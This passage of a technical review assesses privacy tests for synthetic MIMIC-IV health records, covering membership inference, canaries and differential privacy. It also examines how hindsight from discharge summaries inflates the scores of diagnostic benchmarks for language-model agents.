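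How much membership in the training data reveals depends on who was eligible for it. If a generator was trained only on people with HIV, learning that a neighbour was in the training data reveals that the neighbour has HIV. Pilgram and colleagues point out that many papers describe this danger but don't test for it, because they draw all their candidates from the same population as the training data. In the HIV example, the attacker would already know that every candidate was infected. If a generator was trained on all of MIMIC-IV, membership reveals little, since anyone who knows that the 67-year-old was in that hospital in 2015 could guess that she is in the database. Membership would reveal much more if the generator was trained only on the database's cancer patients.

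To test for attribute disclosure, the tester trains a model on the synthetic data to predict a sensitive fact from details an attacker might know. The tester then scores its predictions separately for people who were in the generator's training data and people who weren't. The second score is needed to show how well the model can guess from general medical patterns alone. If synthetic charts show that doctors often give insulin for high potassium, anyone can guess that a 67-year-old with high potassium received insulin, whether or not the generator saw her chart.

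The panel also wants the prediction to be good in absolute terms. Scores of 0.9 for members and 0.6 for non-members differ by the same amount as 0.4 and 0.1, but a score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, so only the first pair is cause for concern.

### Why a close match proves little

Identity disclosure is the hardest of the three to test, so researchers often measure how close synthetic records are to real ones instead, and treat a near match as a leak. Pilgram and colleagues found that this is the most common kind of privacy measure for synthetic data, and the panel recommended against using it alone.

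Suppose a generator produces a record of a 67-year-old woman with abdominal pain, a potassium of 5.9 and a dose of insulin, and it closely matches a real patient's chart. A generator that never saw the real chart could easily produce the same record, because nothing in it is unusual. A synthetic record can also be the nearest match for several real people at once. If it matches a patient's age and sex but has a different diagnosis, an attacker who trusts it will draw a false conclusion about that patient.

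Distance measures can also miss a leak. A synthetic chart could differ from the 67-year-old's in dozens of laboratory values but still share a rare diagnosis with her and have the same gap of exactly 100 days between admissions. A measure that weights every field equally would place the two charts far apart. This supports the panel's advice to base the tests on the details an attacker is likely to know. In a simulation by Pilgram and colleagues, the estimated membership risk fell on average as they compared more fields, so comparing whole records is not necessarily more cautious.

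Distance is more useful when compared between two groups. *Holdout-Based Empirical Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* checks whether synthetic records lie closer to the training records than to real records held back from training. If they don't, the paper treats this as strong evidence that the generator learned general patterns. This comparison deals with the common-patient problem, but it assesses the dataset as a whole, so a few exposed patients would barely affect the result.

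### What an average conceals

In an invented example, a generator is trained on 10,000 patients, and a tester mixes them with 10,000 others. An attack confidently flags 101 people as training patients, correctly in 100 cases. Its answers for the remaining 19,899 are no better than chance, so about half are right. In total, about 10,050 of its 20,000 answers are correct, or 50.25%.

Chance alone would typically move such a score by about 0.35 points, so nobody could tell this attack from random guessing by its accuracy. But each of the 101 people on its list was almost certainly in the training data.

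All four generators that Stibbe and colleagues compared come with a membership test, and all four scored close to 50%.

| Generator | What the attack looks at | How it decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEHR | How predictable a chart is to a model trained on synthetic charts | A trained classifier | AUROC 0.505 |
| HALO | The codes at each visit, in order | Calls the closest half members | 50.1% and 49.2% accuracy on two datasets |
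| CEHR-GPT | Age, sex, race and an unordered set of codes | Distance below a fixed limit | 49.97% accuracy |
| RawMed | The text of the table rows, position by position | Distance below an unreported limit | 49.8% accuracy on MIMIC-IV |

The hypothetical attack would have an AUROC of about 0.505, the same as PromptEHR's. The published figure therefore can't rule out that PromptEHR exposes 1% of its patients, though it doesn't show that it does.

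The tests also differ too much to rank the generators by their results. CEHR-GPT's test ignores the order of events, and only 7% of records fall within its distance limit. RawMed's attack code is unreleased, but its paper gives Hamming distance, the number of positions where two sequences differ, as an example of the measure. With it, changing one digit of a potassium result could count as much as changing the drug. One extra event could also shift the rows after it out of alignment, so a memorised chart with a single added row might look unrelated to the original.

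Researchers still commonly treat an average attack score near 0.5 as proof of privacy. For example, *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* describes privacy as "empirically verified" because its attacks scored about 0.50.

### Some patients are much easier to detect

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk one patient at a time. Their study, in *Nature*'s August issue, covers seven medical datasets. For each, they trained 200 small diagnostic models, each on a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had seen any given record and about 100 had not. Models tend to be slightly more confident about records they trained on. The risk for a record *x* is the probability that a model trained on it is more confident than one that wasn't:

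risk(*x*) = Φ((*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₀²))

Here *μ*₁ and *σ*₁ are the average and spread of the confidence scores from models that saw the record, *μ*₀ and *σ*₀ are the same for models that didn't, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 apart and both spreads are 0.5, the risk is Φ(1.41), or 0.92. A risk of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess. A patient's risk is the highest risk among her records, since an attacker needs to recognise only one.

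Attacks on a whole dataset did little better than guessing, but a small group of patients in every dataset had a risk close to 1. One dataset was the emergency module of MIMIC-IV, with 418,007 records from 201,213 patients, which the models used to predict whether a patient would be admitted. Some of those patients remained highly exposed when the attacker knew only their age, sex, main complaints and triage measurements, which a relative who came to the hospital with them might well know.

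Some groups of patients were more exposed than others. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency records, patients on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) were 126% more common than in the dataset as a whole. Black patients were 31% more common and cancer patients 18%. Across the datasets, small groups tended to be over-represented among the exposed patients. A likely reason is that a model has few similar records to learn from, so it depends more on each one.

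Larger models exposed more people. On a set of skin images, the share of people with a risk of 0.95 or more was zero for a small network and one in ten for a much larger one. The larger network had also trained first on millions of ordinary photographs and used sharper images, so size may not be the only reason.

All of these models were classifiers, which return a probability rather than write records. Knolle and colleagues expect the method to work on generators with little change, but it would take a lot of computing power, and they leave it to future work. Their risk figures apply to a very well-informed attacker, since an outsider can't train 200 versions of somebody else's model.

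An attack that needs less compute, using a single comparison model, scored 0.65 on a public chest X-ray model trained on MIMIC-CXR and 0.61 on another. But the X-rays each model had not been trained on came from a different hospital than its training X-rays, so the scores may partly reflect differences between hospitals.

### A faster membership test

Pathak, Basak and Jana (2026), in *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators*, use closeness as one ingredient of a membership test, which the consensus panel accepts. For each real record, they find the distance *d* to the nearest synthetic record. They then draw two smooth curves, one showing how common each distance is among training records and one showing the same for other records. (A kernel density estimator draws such a curve by adding up a small bump at every observed distance.)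 If *f*₁ and *f*₀ are the heights of the two curves, and members and non-members are equally common, then:

P(member | *d*) = *f*₁(*d*) / (*f*₁(*d*) + *f*₀(*d*))

If the training curve is 6 high at some distance and the other curve is 2 high, a record at that distance has a 75% chance of being a training record.

They ran the test on six generators with MIMIC-IV data cut down to 20 columns. It identified members with 89.0% accuracy for the worst generator, TVAE, and 59.4% for the best, DPGAN, which adds noise during training. The other four scored between 68% and 80%. All six figures are well above the 50% reported for the four sequence generators. But none of these six generators produces a timeline of events, so the results don't directly apply to RawMed.

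Reaching 89% also requires the training records themselves, correctly labelled, so a data holder could use the test to audit a release, but an outsider couldn't run it. In a version for attackers without labels, the F1 score on MIMIC-IV, which combines false alarms and misses, only approached 0.67, the score an attacker would get by calling everybody a member. It is also unclear how the team divided the data, because the paper describes equal halves in one place and a training set of 351,231 records out of about 430,000 in another. If the two groups differed for any reason other than training, the test would count the difference as leakage.

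The method's main advantage is speed. A shadow-model attack took almost 21 hours to assess ten MIMIC-IV records for one generator. The new method assessed 48,000 records in 27 seconds on the same kind of processor, after a one-time distance calculation that took up to 90 minutes.

It also gives each record a probability, so testers can check the most confident guesses. Pathak and colleagues suggest that the rate at which an attack catches training records should be no more than 20 times the rate at which it wrongly flags others. The hypothetical attack above catches 1% of training patients and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. That ratio is 100, which exceeds the limit even though the attack's average is only 50.25%.

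### Prompting a model with the start of a chart

Membership tests don't show whether a model can reproduce a chart's contents. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, using EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's history as a sequence of medical codes. It was trained on MIMIC-IV, so they knew which patients were in its training data. They gave it the beginning of a training patient's record and had it generate the rest, hundreds of times for each prompt.

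Longer prompts made the generated histories more similar to the real ones. But the closest matches did not expose any patient, because they were short records of common laboratory tests with mostly normal results.

They then looked for sensitive diagnoses, after removing any directly related codes from the prompt. They flagged a patient if the diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of the generated histories.

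| Diagnosis group | AUROC from age alone | AUROC from first 50 codes | Patients flagged from 50 codes | Flagged patients who had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.74 | 23 | 41% |
| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.75 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.72 | 202 | 72% |

The model flagged no one when it was given only age. It was often right when given 50 codes, but that could be because it had memorised the patient's chart or because it had learned general medical patterns. One flagged patient had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of white blood cell, and the model predicted HIV. Tonekaboni and colleagues call this meaningful reasoning.

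They do count another case as a failure. The prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was soon discharged, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of histories. They see no relevant cue in the prompt, but heavy drinking is a well-known cause of falls, and 31% is barely above the threshold. The prediction could easily be ordinary generalisation.

To separate the two explanations, they changed the patient's age and ran the prompt again. If a small change made the prediction disappear, the model had probably tied it to one person. In the two examples they discuss, the prediction held at similar ages. The comparison that Pilgram's panel recommends would be more convincing. It uses the same kind of prompts, built from patients the model had never seen, to measure how often the model gets such diagnoses right without memorising anything. The main results don't include those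 figures.

The remaining tests found little evidence of exposure. A classifier could not recover the sensitive diagnoses from the model's internal representation of a patient, and a membership attack on 10,000 records showed no significant difference between training patients and others, although that result is also an average across records. Prompts that combined an age with a diagnosis or procedure found only once in the training data produced two worrying cases, sedative dependence and a mild manic episode. Both codes already point strongly to the sensitive category under test, so the model could reveal little beyond what was in the prompt.

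### Random labels

Stibbe and colleagues remove the ambiguity by adding a random label, A or B, to the end of 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients' records. No medical knowledge could predict the label. Privacy researchers call such planted items canaries. The team trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the labelled records. They also labelled the records of 28,560 other patients, which they kept out of training.

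After reading a record, the model gives each label a raw score, called a logit. The difference between the logits of the correct and the wrong label gives the probability *p* that the model assigns to the correct one, and a memorisation score *m*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−difference))

*m* = 2*p* − 1

A difference of 2 gives *p* = 0.88 and *m* = 0.76. A difference of 0 gives *m* = 0, and a strong preference for the wrong label gives an *m* near −1. The average *m* was 0.969 for the training patients and −0.002 for the other patients.

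The model had memorised clinical events too. Given enough of a training patient's record, it reproduced the next 100 tokens almost perfectly. It did much worse on patients it hadn't seen, and longer prompts hardly helped.

Stibbe and colleagues ran this experiment to check that the audit works, using a model they had deliberately overfitted. They intended the model for about 230,000 patients but trained it on 1,000, with hundreds of passes over the same records. It had about 42 parameters for every token of training data. A model trained normally on the full set would see each record far fewer times and have far less room to store it, so this experiment can't show whether its average *m* would be close to zero or well above it. Nor can it show whether patients with higher scores are the ones whose charts the model can reproduce, because nearly every training patient scored close to 1.

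The audit is also unreliable for identifying individual patients, because the model was often very confident about the labels of patients it had never seen, and was wrong about as often as it was right. A score of 0.95 for the 67-year-old could therefore be luck. Only an excess of high scores over equally extreme low ones, across many patients, is evidence of memorisation. Drawing each label from thousands of options would make lucky guesses rare. Developers also have to add the labels before training, so nobody can run this audit on a finished generator.

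### Differential privacy

The tests above look for leaks after training, while differential privacy limits them in advance. It requires that the output of a random procedure, such as training a generator and sampling from it, would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Formally, a procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible outputs:

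P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

The number *ε* (epsilon), known as the privacy budget, limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and *δ* (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. The next table treats *δ* as zero. Its third column gives the highest possible chance, with the 67-year-old's record included, of an outcome that would have a 1% chance without it. The last column gives the best accuracy any membership attack could reach on an even mix of members and non-members.

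| *ε* | *e*^*ε* | Highest chance with her record | Best possible membership attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At an *ε* of 5 or 8, differential privacy guarantees almost no protection. Real attacks usually succeed far less than the guarantee allows, so such a generator may still be safe in practice, but only testing can show that. Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommend running the same disclosure tests on differentially private data unless *ε* is close to 0. Some researchers call any *ε* under 3 low, while others accept anything under 10.

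Developers usually apply differential privacy during training. At each step, they calculate how much each record would change the model, cap that amount, and add random noise. The protection a patient gets depends on whether a "record" is a note, a visit or a person. If the guarantee covers single admissions, the worst-case privacy loss for a patient with two admissions is twice the stated budget. Knolle and colleagues found that stronger noise lowered the risk for patients, but at *ε* = 1 the risk for some still exceeded the theoretical limit. They attribute this to patients who contributed several records, and recommend applying the guarantee to the whole patient.

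### What the noise costs

Some of the drawbacks of differential privacy follow from its definition. If one patient in the training data has a certain disease, and a generator would have a 1% chance of producing that disease without her chart, then at *ε* = 1 it can have at most a 2.7% chance with it. The guarantee suppresses whatever depends on a single person. With ten such patients the limit is much looser, but the added noise can still hide what they have in common. Rare cases are already the hardest for test builders to get from generators, and differential privacy makes them harder to get.

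The most relevant attempt on MIMIC-IV is *Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (Wu, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025), which used about 122,000 discharge notes. Its system splits each note into up to six sections and extracts the medical terms from each. A small language model, trained under differential privacy with budgets of 2, 5 and 8, then writes new sections from lists of terms. The system writes several versions of each note and keeps the one that is most predictable according to a medical language model.

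Wu and colleagues report that models trained on the synthetic notes did about as well on tasks such as assigning diagnosis codes as models trained on real ones. The synthetic notes also resembled real notes more closely than those from earlier differentially private methods did. These results are encouraging for using the notes as training data, but they are weaker evidence that the notes would make good test cases. Assigning common codes doesn't require each note to be coherent, and choosing the most predictable version of a note favours smooth, typical text over the untidiness of real notes.

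The formal guarantee also covers less than it appears to. Wu and colleagues found that more than half of the notes contain a medical term that appears in no other note. In sections such as the hospital course and medication, over 96% of notes have a unique combination of terms. Their method makes adding noise to the terms optional, and without noise the generated note follows a real patient's list of terms. They also treat MIMIC-III as public data and train the term-writing model on it without privacy protection. Some patients are in both databases, so the guarantee covers these patients' MIMIC-IV notes but not their MIMIC-III notes.

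Results for other kinds of data are mixed. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) found that synthetic data from a behavioural health study were still adequate for prediction at *ε* = 5. In *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research*, the only two methods that produced sufficiently useful data ran without differential privacy and had lower privacy ratings. On MIMIC-IV, DPGAN was the safest of the six generators that Pathak and colleagues tested, but they didn't measure how realistic its records were.

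### A second layer on de-identified records

MIMIC-IV's makers removed names and shifted dates before any generator was trained on the records. Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, showed that such de-identification does not prevent membership inference. They trained a classifier on 8,066 de-identified discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, and their attack separated training notes from others with an AUROC of 0.79. The attack uses the whole text of a note, so it can still work when names are masked.

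Halving the number of training notes and cutting their maximum length from 4,000 tokens to 1,500 reduced the attacker's advantage (the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms) from 0.47 to 0.36, but it lowered the classifier's F1 score from 0.71 to 0.64. Sarkar and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write synthetic notes from key phrases in the real ones. When these were nearly as useful for training as the real notes, they carried similar privacy risks.

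The attacker in this scenario must already have the patient's note. For MIMIC-IV, that mostly means the hospital, the patient, or a credentialed researcher who can already look her up in the database. De-identification also limits the harm from memorisation. If a generator repeated the 67-year-old's chart word for word, it would reveal no more than credentialed researchers can already read, and her name would appear only if the masking had missed it.

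Synthetic records protect patients by breaking the link between one record and one person. To expose a patient, the generator would have to reproduce enough of her chart, and someone would then have to recognise it as hers. If a generator reproduced one training chart in 1,000, and an attacker could identify 0.34% of those, the rate in the New York University experiment, about three patients in a million would be exposed, assuming the two events were independent.

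The risk that a model memorises a chart and the risk that someone recognises it are probably not independent. An unusual chart is easier to recognise and, judging by the results of Knolle and colleagues, probably easier for a model to memorise, so the true figure for patients with rare conditions would be higher than an estimate that assumes independence. Leaving out identifying details lowers both risks. RawMed's charts, for example, cover only 12 hours, so they can't contain the 100 days between the patient's admissions.

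Rewriting real notes can also provide a second layer of protection. *DP-IPI* (2026) applies differential privacy to the indirect identifiers that remain in MIMIC-III notes after masking. Rewriting could preserve more of the case than generating a new patient would, but each rewritten note still describes one real person.

Either kind of layer is most useful when records leave the group of credentialed users, such as in a public benchmark. Everyone in that group can already read the real charts, so a synthetic version loses realism and protects very little. But PhysioNet's guidelines on derived data still apply, so a test builder who adds noise loses some of the rare cases and still has to keep the result under the same restrictions.

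## Hindsight in cases written from discharge summaries

Whoever writes a discharge summary already knows how the illness turned out. A test case based on the summary can therefore contain hindsight, which is information included only because the writer knew the outcome. Masking the patient's name does not remove this information.

Suppose the 67-year-old's abdominal pain in March 2015 was caused by a blocked bowel. The triage nurse typed "abd pain" when the patient arrived. Days later, her doctor's summary described two days of cramping pain with vomiting, no gas since the previous morning, and an operation on her womb twenty years earlier. Scar tissue from old operations often causes blockages. This part of the summary doesn't name the blockage, but most doctors would suspect one after reading it.

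A good emergency doctor would have learned some of that detail within minutes by asking about vomiting and past operations. But the patient may also have mentioned a sore knee and a new tablet, which the author left out because neither had turned out to matter. The summary doesn't show how much the author left out, and a language model that rewrites it as a test case works only from what the author kept.

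### Three routes for hindsight

Zhu and colleagues built their 27,489-case cohort to measure this effect. Their audit, HindAudit, separates three routes by which the outcome can reach an agent:

- The simulator that invents missing test results may receive the final diagnosis, as in SDBench and DiagGym.
- The simulator may receive the patient's history from the discharge summary.
- The agent may read a case text that someone wrote from the discharge summary.

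For the simulator routes, Zhu and colleagues measured how strongly a set of laboratory results points to the right diagnosis using statistical models, which they call judges, trained only on real patients' results. The main judge uses the 300 most common laboratory items, including which are abnormal and which are missing, to assign a probability to each of 50 diagnosis groups. If a simulator's results pointed to the right group more strongly than the hospital's own results did, that would suggest the simulator had leaked the diagnosis.

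Each of the 1,053 admissions had four versions of its case text. Three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Microsoft's Phi-4, all open models, read one version at a time and ranked the 50 groups. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. In a separate experiment, six agents started from three of the versions and could then order up to eight examinations and see the real results.

| Text | What it contains | Four models, text only | Six agents, with tests |
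|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | Not tested |
| Arrival information | Sex, triage record, allergies, past and family history | 25.4% | 30.7% |
| Benchmark-style summary | A language model's account of the patient before arrival | 39.7% | 37.9% |
| Discharge history | The discharge summary up to the physical examination | 45.3% | 43.2% |

The four models were on average 14.2 points more accurate with the benchmark-style summary than with the arrival information, and 19.8 points more accurate with the discharge history, each with a margin of error of a little over two points. Llama 3.1 8B, which the team added later and left out of the averages, gained even more. MIMIC-CDM's agents also start from a history taken from the discharge summary, although its builders removed patients whose history named the disease. The audit didn't test that benchmark, so the size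 of the effect there is unknown.

A model needs little medical reasoning to benefit from the extra text. A simple classifier that weighs words and short phrases showed almost the same gaps as the language models. On a separate set of 2,748 patients, it identified the right group for 55.9% from the discharge history alone, compared with 40.0% for a judge that read all the real examination results. The opening text of such a case can therefore reveal more than the tests an agent is supposed to order.

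The gains were largest for diseases that doctors usually confirm with a scan or a procedure. The summary raised accuracy by 48 points for blocked bowels, 45 for abdominal hernias and 34 for strokes caused by a blocked artery. It didn't help with headache or nausea, where the diagnosis is practically the same as the complaint. These figures are rough because each group had only 10 to 31 patients.

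The summaries' smoother prose explains little of the gap. When the team had the same model rewrite the arrival information as a narrative, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Changing the wording of the prompt had a larger effect. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's gain from the summary fell from 14.9 points to 10.0, and its gain from the discharge history fell from 20.7 to 7.1. Both gains remained positive, but their size depended on the prompt, so the prompt should be reported with them.

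### Why deleting the diagnosis isn't enough

Benchmark builders usually guard against hindsight by removing the name of the disease. The audit's summaries had all passed DiagGym's check for a stated diagnosis, yet 46.9% still contained a diagnosis word.

The team then deleted diagnosis terms from every version. All the accuracies fell by three to five points, including those for the arrival information, so the gaps hardly changed (14.8 points for the summary and 20.3 for the discharge history). When they also deleted words about tests, treatment, the hospital course and past history, the word-based classifier still got 49.9% right from the summaries, compared with 35.8% from the complaint alone.

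This is because the remaining words can still suggest a diagnosis. "Melena" (black, tarry stools) suggests bleeding in the gut, and "flatus" (gas) suggests a blocked bowel. A list of disease names contains neither word, and it often misses abbreviations such as "PE" for pulmonary embolism.

Replacing the name of a diagnosis with a marker can make the diagnosis easier to predict. The word-based classifier's accuracy on the summaries rose from 49.1% to 52.5% when a marker replaced each diagnosis term, probably because the markers show how often and where the note named the disease. Deleting the terms gave 49.5%. The language models scored about the same either way, so this mainly affects people who audit benchmarks with simple classifiers.

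Builders still rely on these methods. *MMRareBench* (2026), a benchmark of rare-disease cases with images, removes titles, abstracts and conclusions, replaces the diagnosis and its synonyms with a marker, and rejects about 30% of candidate questions in automated checks. *VeriDx* (2026) uses a model to find a phrase that gives away the confirmed diagnosis, then removes that phrase. Neither method would change the description of the 67-year-old's cramps, vomiting and old operation.

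### Agents that can order tests

All six agents, which ranged from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters, scored higher with the benchmark text, by an average of 7.2 points for the summary and 12.5 for the discharge history. These gaps are smaller than those for text alone, probably because an agent that starts with little information can make up some of the difference by ordering tests.

The six agents ranked almost the same with the summary as with the arrival information. Only Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model swapped places. The strongest agent came first both times, scoring 38.7% from the arrival information and 48.7% from the discharge history.

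That is somewhat reassuring for developers who use a benchmark to compare models. But agents that differ tenfold in size should be fairly easy to rank with any reasonable test. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether agents of similar strength keep their order, and the models at the top of a leaderboard are often only a few points apart.

### From an exploratory result to a replication

The team had set out to study simulators. Before each main test, it recorded the hypothesis and the rule for success in a dated protocol. None of the five simulator tests found the leak the team was looking for. A registered test of the summaries also failed, because the probabilities that two classifiers gave to the right diagnosis differed by only 0.002. The classifier that read the summaries was right 13.4 points more often, but it was much less confident in its answers, which hid the improvement. The team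 still reported the test as failed, under its own rules.

The team found the gap between the four versions in a later, exploratory analysis, where chance patterns are easy to find, so they registered a replication on 1,091 other patients. Both gaps had to be statistically significant and at least five points wide. They were 11.1 points for the summary and 18.1 for the discharge history. The replication makes a fluke unlikely, but it provides little evidence about other hospitals because these patients came from the same cohort at the same hospital.

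### What simulators leak and what they lose

In tests on 460 patients, telling the simulators the final diagnosis raised the judges' accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Giving them the history from the discharge summary had a slightly larger effect. Even when the simulators had both, their results pointed to the diagnosis less strongly than the real ones did.

The audit measures that loss as signal retention. Let *p*(sim) be the average probability that a judge gives to the true diagnosis group when it reads simulated results, *p*(real) the same for real results, and *c* the probability from pure guessing, which is 1/50 or 0.02:

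retention = (*p*(sim) − *c*) / (*p*(real) − *c*)

A value of 1 means that the simulated results are as informative to the judge as the real ones, and 0 means that they are uninformative. A value above 1 would be a sign of leakage.

For example, 175 of the test patients were in eight groups that blood and urine tests usually establish, such as kidney failure and urinary infection. The judge gave the true group an average probability of 0.264 from real results and 0.110 from the results of a prompted gatekeeper with 32 billion parameters. The gatekeeper's retention is (0.110 − 0.02) / (0.264 − 0.02), or about 37% of the signal. Dividing 0.110 by 0.264 would give 42%, but by that method even useless results would seem to keep 8%. For all 460 patients, the same gatekeeper kept 32%.

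The next table shows retention when each simulator generated its results from the patient's file alone. The simple judge is a linear model that uses only the values and which tests are missing. The stronger judge can also detect combinations of results.

| Simulator | Simple judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| DiagGym, trained on MIMIC-IV | 72% | 76% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 16% | 43% |
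| Prompted Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 32% | 58% |
| Prompted Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 27% | 62% |
| Prompted Phi-4, 14 billion | 20% | 49% |

The choice of judge changes the percentages a lot, but the trained simulator ranks first under both judges. Increasing the model size from 32 to 72 billion parameters made no clear difference. DiagGym could have done well by memorizing MIMIC-IV patients, but it kept 70% of the signal on 225 patients held out of its training, nearly the same as its 72% here.

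Prompted gatekeepers also make patients too typical. If a patient with kidney failure has normal potassium, a gatekeeper given the diagnosis may still report a high value such as 5.9, because most such patients have high potassium. The 32-billion-parameter gatekeeper changed 61% of such unexpectedly normal results to the typical abnormal ones when it had the history and the diagnosis, and 39% when it had only the patient's sex and complaint.

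This could help an agent even though the results carry less information overall. In the eight laboratory-based groups, a 32-billion-parameter agent listed the right diagnosis among its top five for 14 more of the 175 patients (8.0 percentage points) with the gatekeeper's results than with real ones. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gatekeeper supplies the few textbook values an agent looks for, while the other values become less informative. Their evidence is weak because they chose the groups after the main tests, and the agent's first choice was right only 1.7 points more often, which is within the margin of error.

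Their registered test of agents can't settle the question, because the agent got 20.7% right with real laboratory results and 19.6% with none. It hardly used the results, so no simulator could have changed its score much. The simulator experiments also covered only laboratory panels. Scan reports are free text, which gives a gatekeeper that knows the diagnosis more room to hint at it, so the leak there could be larger.

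### How much of the gap is hindsight

The gap in model scores between the case texts is an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival version also leaves out things a doctor would know on arrival. MIMIC-IV has no note written by an emergency doctor at that point, so this version lacks the patient's own account of her illness. Its vital signs and past history added only 0.2 points to what the models scored from sex and complaint alone, and a few minutes of conversation would surely have added more.

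The arrival version has other flaws, which affect the gap in opposite directions. It leaves out the patient's regular drugs, and the makers of MIMIC-IV had already removed her social history, so it understates what a doctor could have known. But it takes past illnesses from the discharge summary, and 32% of the arrival texts contain a diagnosis term, which may make the gap look smaller than it is. Many of those terms are long-standing conditions that a doctor would already have known about.

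A large part of the gap probably comes from ordinary history-taking, because the most telling words are mostly symptoms that emergency doctors routinely ask about. The scores are still unrealistic, because drawing out those symptoms is part of the diagnostic work. When the opening paragraph of a benchmark case mentions that the 67-year-old has passed no gas, the agent doesn't have to find that out, so the case is easier than it would be on the ward, whether the detail came from hindsight or from a good interview.

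The choice of models also limits the audit. Zhu and colleagues ran everything on their own server to keep patient records away from outside services, so they couldn't test o4-mini, which SDBench uses as its gatekeeper, or any other commercial model. Their Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and Llama models are well behind the best current ones. A stronger model might make better use of a terse triage record, which would narrow the gap, or of the clues in a discharge history, which would widen it. The cohort also contains no rare diseases.

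### Rare diseases

Hindsight may be a bigger problem for rare diseases, because one detail can identify the illness. *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage*, a 2026 audit of rare-disease diagnosis by Yang, Liu and colleagues, showed that language models infer the diagnosis from mentions of treatment in narratives written after the fact. If a case mentions a drug that doctors give for only one inherited disorder, the model can name the disorder without using the symptoms. Zhu and colleagues cite the audit as the work closest to their own finding on case texts.

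Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Observed, Curated, Reused*, found that the answer can also leak through the reference material that a diagnostic system consults. They studied programs that compare a patient's symptoms with the Human Phenotype Ontology, a public catalogue of disease symptoms. Its curators take many entries from published case reports, and test builders take patients from the same reports. A program can therefore compare a patient with an entry based on her own case report.

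The team followed 991 such patients through successive releases of the catalogue. They scored the programs by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a patient 1 if the right disease comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and so on, then averages. The main program scored 0.26 on the release just before the catalogue cited the patient's report and 0.84 on the first release that cited it. When the team stripped the later release of every entry that cited the report, the score fell to 0.05. Adding unrelated papers from the same period changed the score by only 0.002, so general growth of the catalogue doesn't explain the jump.

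The 0.05 exaggerates how badly the program does without the report, because the team deleted entries even if other papers also supported them, and because rival diseases had gained entries in the meantime. When the team removed only the entries supported by that report alone, the effect was 0.372, about half the main estimate but still very large.

MIMIC-IV's patients don't come from published case reports, so this loop shouldn't arise in tests built on it. A similar one could arise if an agent can search a library of past MIMIC-IV cases that includes the 67-year-old's June admission, because the agent may find the answer to her March case there. Ahmed and colleagues recommend keeping test patients out of the training data, keeping their case reports out of the reference material, and limiting historical tests to what people knew at the time of the decision.

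### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to publish a second score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders who keep their summaries also report each model's score on information from arrival. A reader who saw scores of 40% and 25%, for example, would have reason to think that the model's accuracy at the bedside lies somewhere between them. The second score requires one more run per model and leaves out patients who have no triage record, about 40% of the audit's test cases.

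Another option is to cut the record off before the disease is first named, as *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) does with hospital records. This suits notes that doctors wrote day by day, although a doctor who already suspects a disease may order a test that gives it away before writing its name. Cutting a discharge summary doesn't remove the hindsight, because even the opening line was written at the end of the stay.

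A stricter method is to keep only the information charted by a cutoff time. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the time of admission as the cutoff for 154,834 emergency visits in MIMIC-IV that ended in admission. The model reads the triage record, repeated vital signs, regular medications, automated electrocardiogram readings, scan findings, and problems from earlier stays. It must then list the diagnoses the hospital billed for the emergency visit, rather than those from the end of the stay.

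The stricter design loses a lot of information. Only 16% of its cases include laboratory results, because the database usually times admitted patients' results at or after admission. The patient's own account of her illness is missing here too. The diagnoses have no timestamps, so nobody can tell whether a doctor reached one before or after the cut-off.

Li and colleagues' cut-off still lets in some later information because it uses the time when staff took a sample, and a laboratory result typically reaches the record 1.2 hours after that. The model can therefore be given a result before the doctors had it, as in OMOP's format. Filtering by the time of the result would fix this but leave even fewer cases with laboratory results.

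Billing clerks assign diagnoses after the visit, so the answer key also had to be checked for hindsight. The team had a language model compare each of the 242,729 diagnoses with the evidence from before admission. It judged 32.7% fully supported, 37.0% partly supported and 30.4% unsupported, for example because they depended on a culture result that came back days later. The main score counts only the fully supported diagnoses. This is fair to the models, but it leaves out patients whose diagnosis could not yet be known on arrival, whom a cautious doctor also has to recognise.

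Under these conditions, most of the untrained models, a group that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored below 0.40 on F1, which penalizes both missed and wrong diagnoses. A small model that the team trained on the other visits reached 0.51. The early cut-off removes hindsight, but a model can still copy some answers, because 43% of the supported diagnoses appeared word for word in the input. The untrained models found 37% to 65% of those, but only 3% to 31% of the ones they had to infer.

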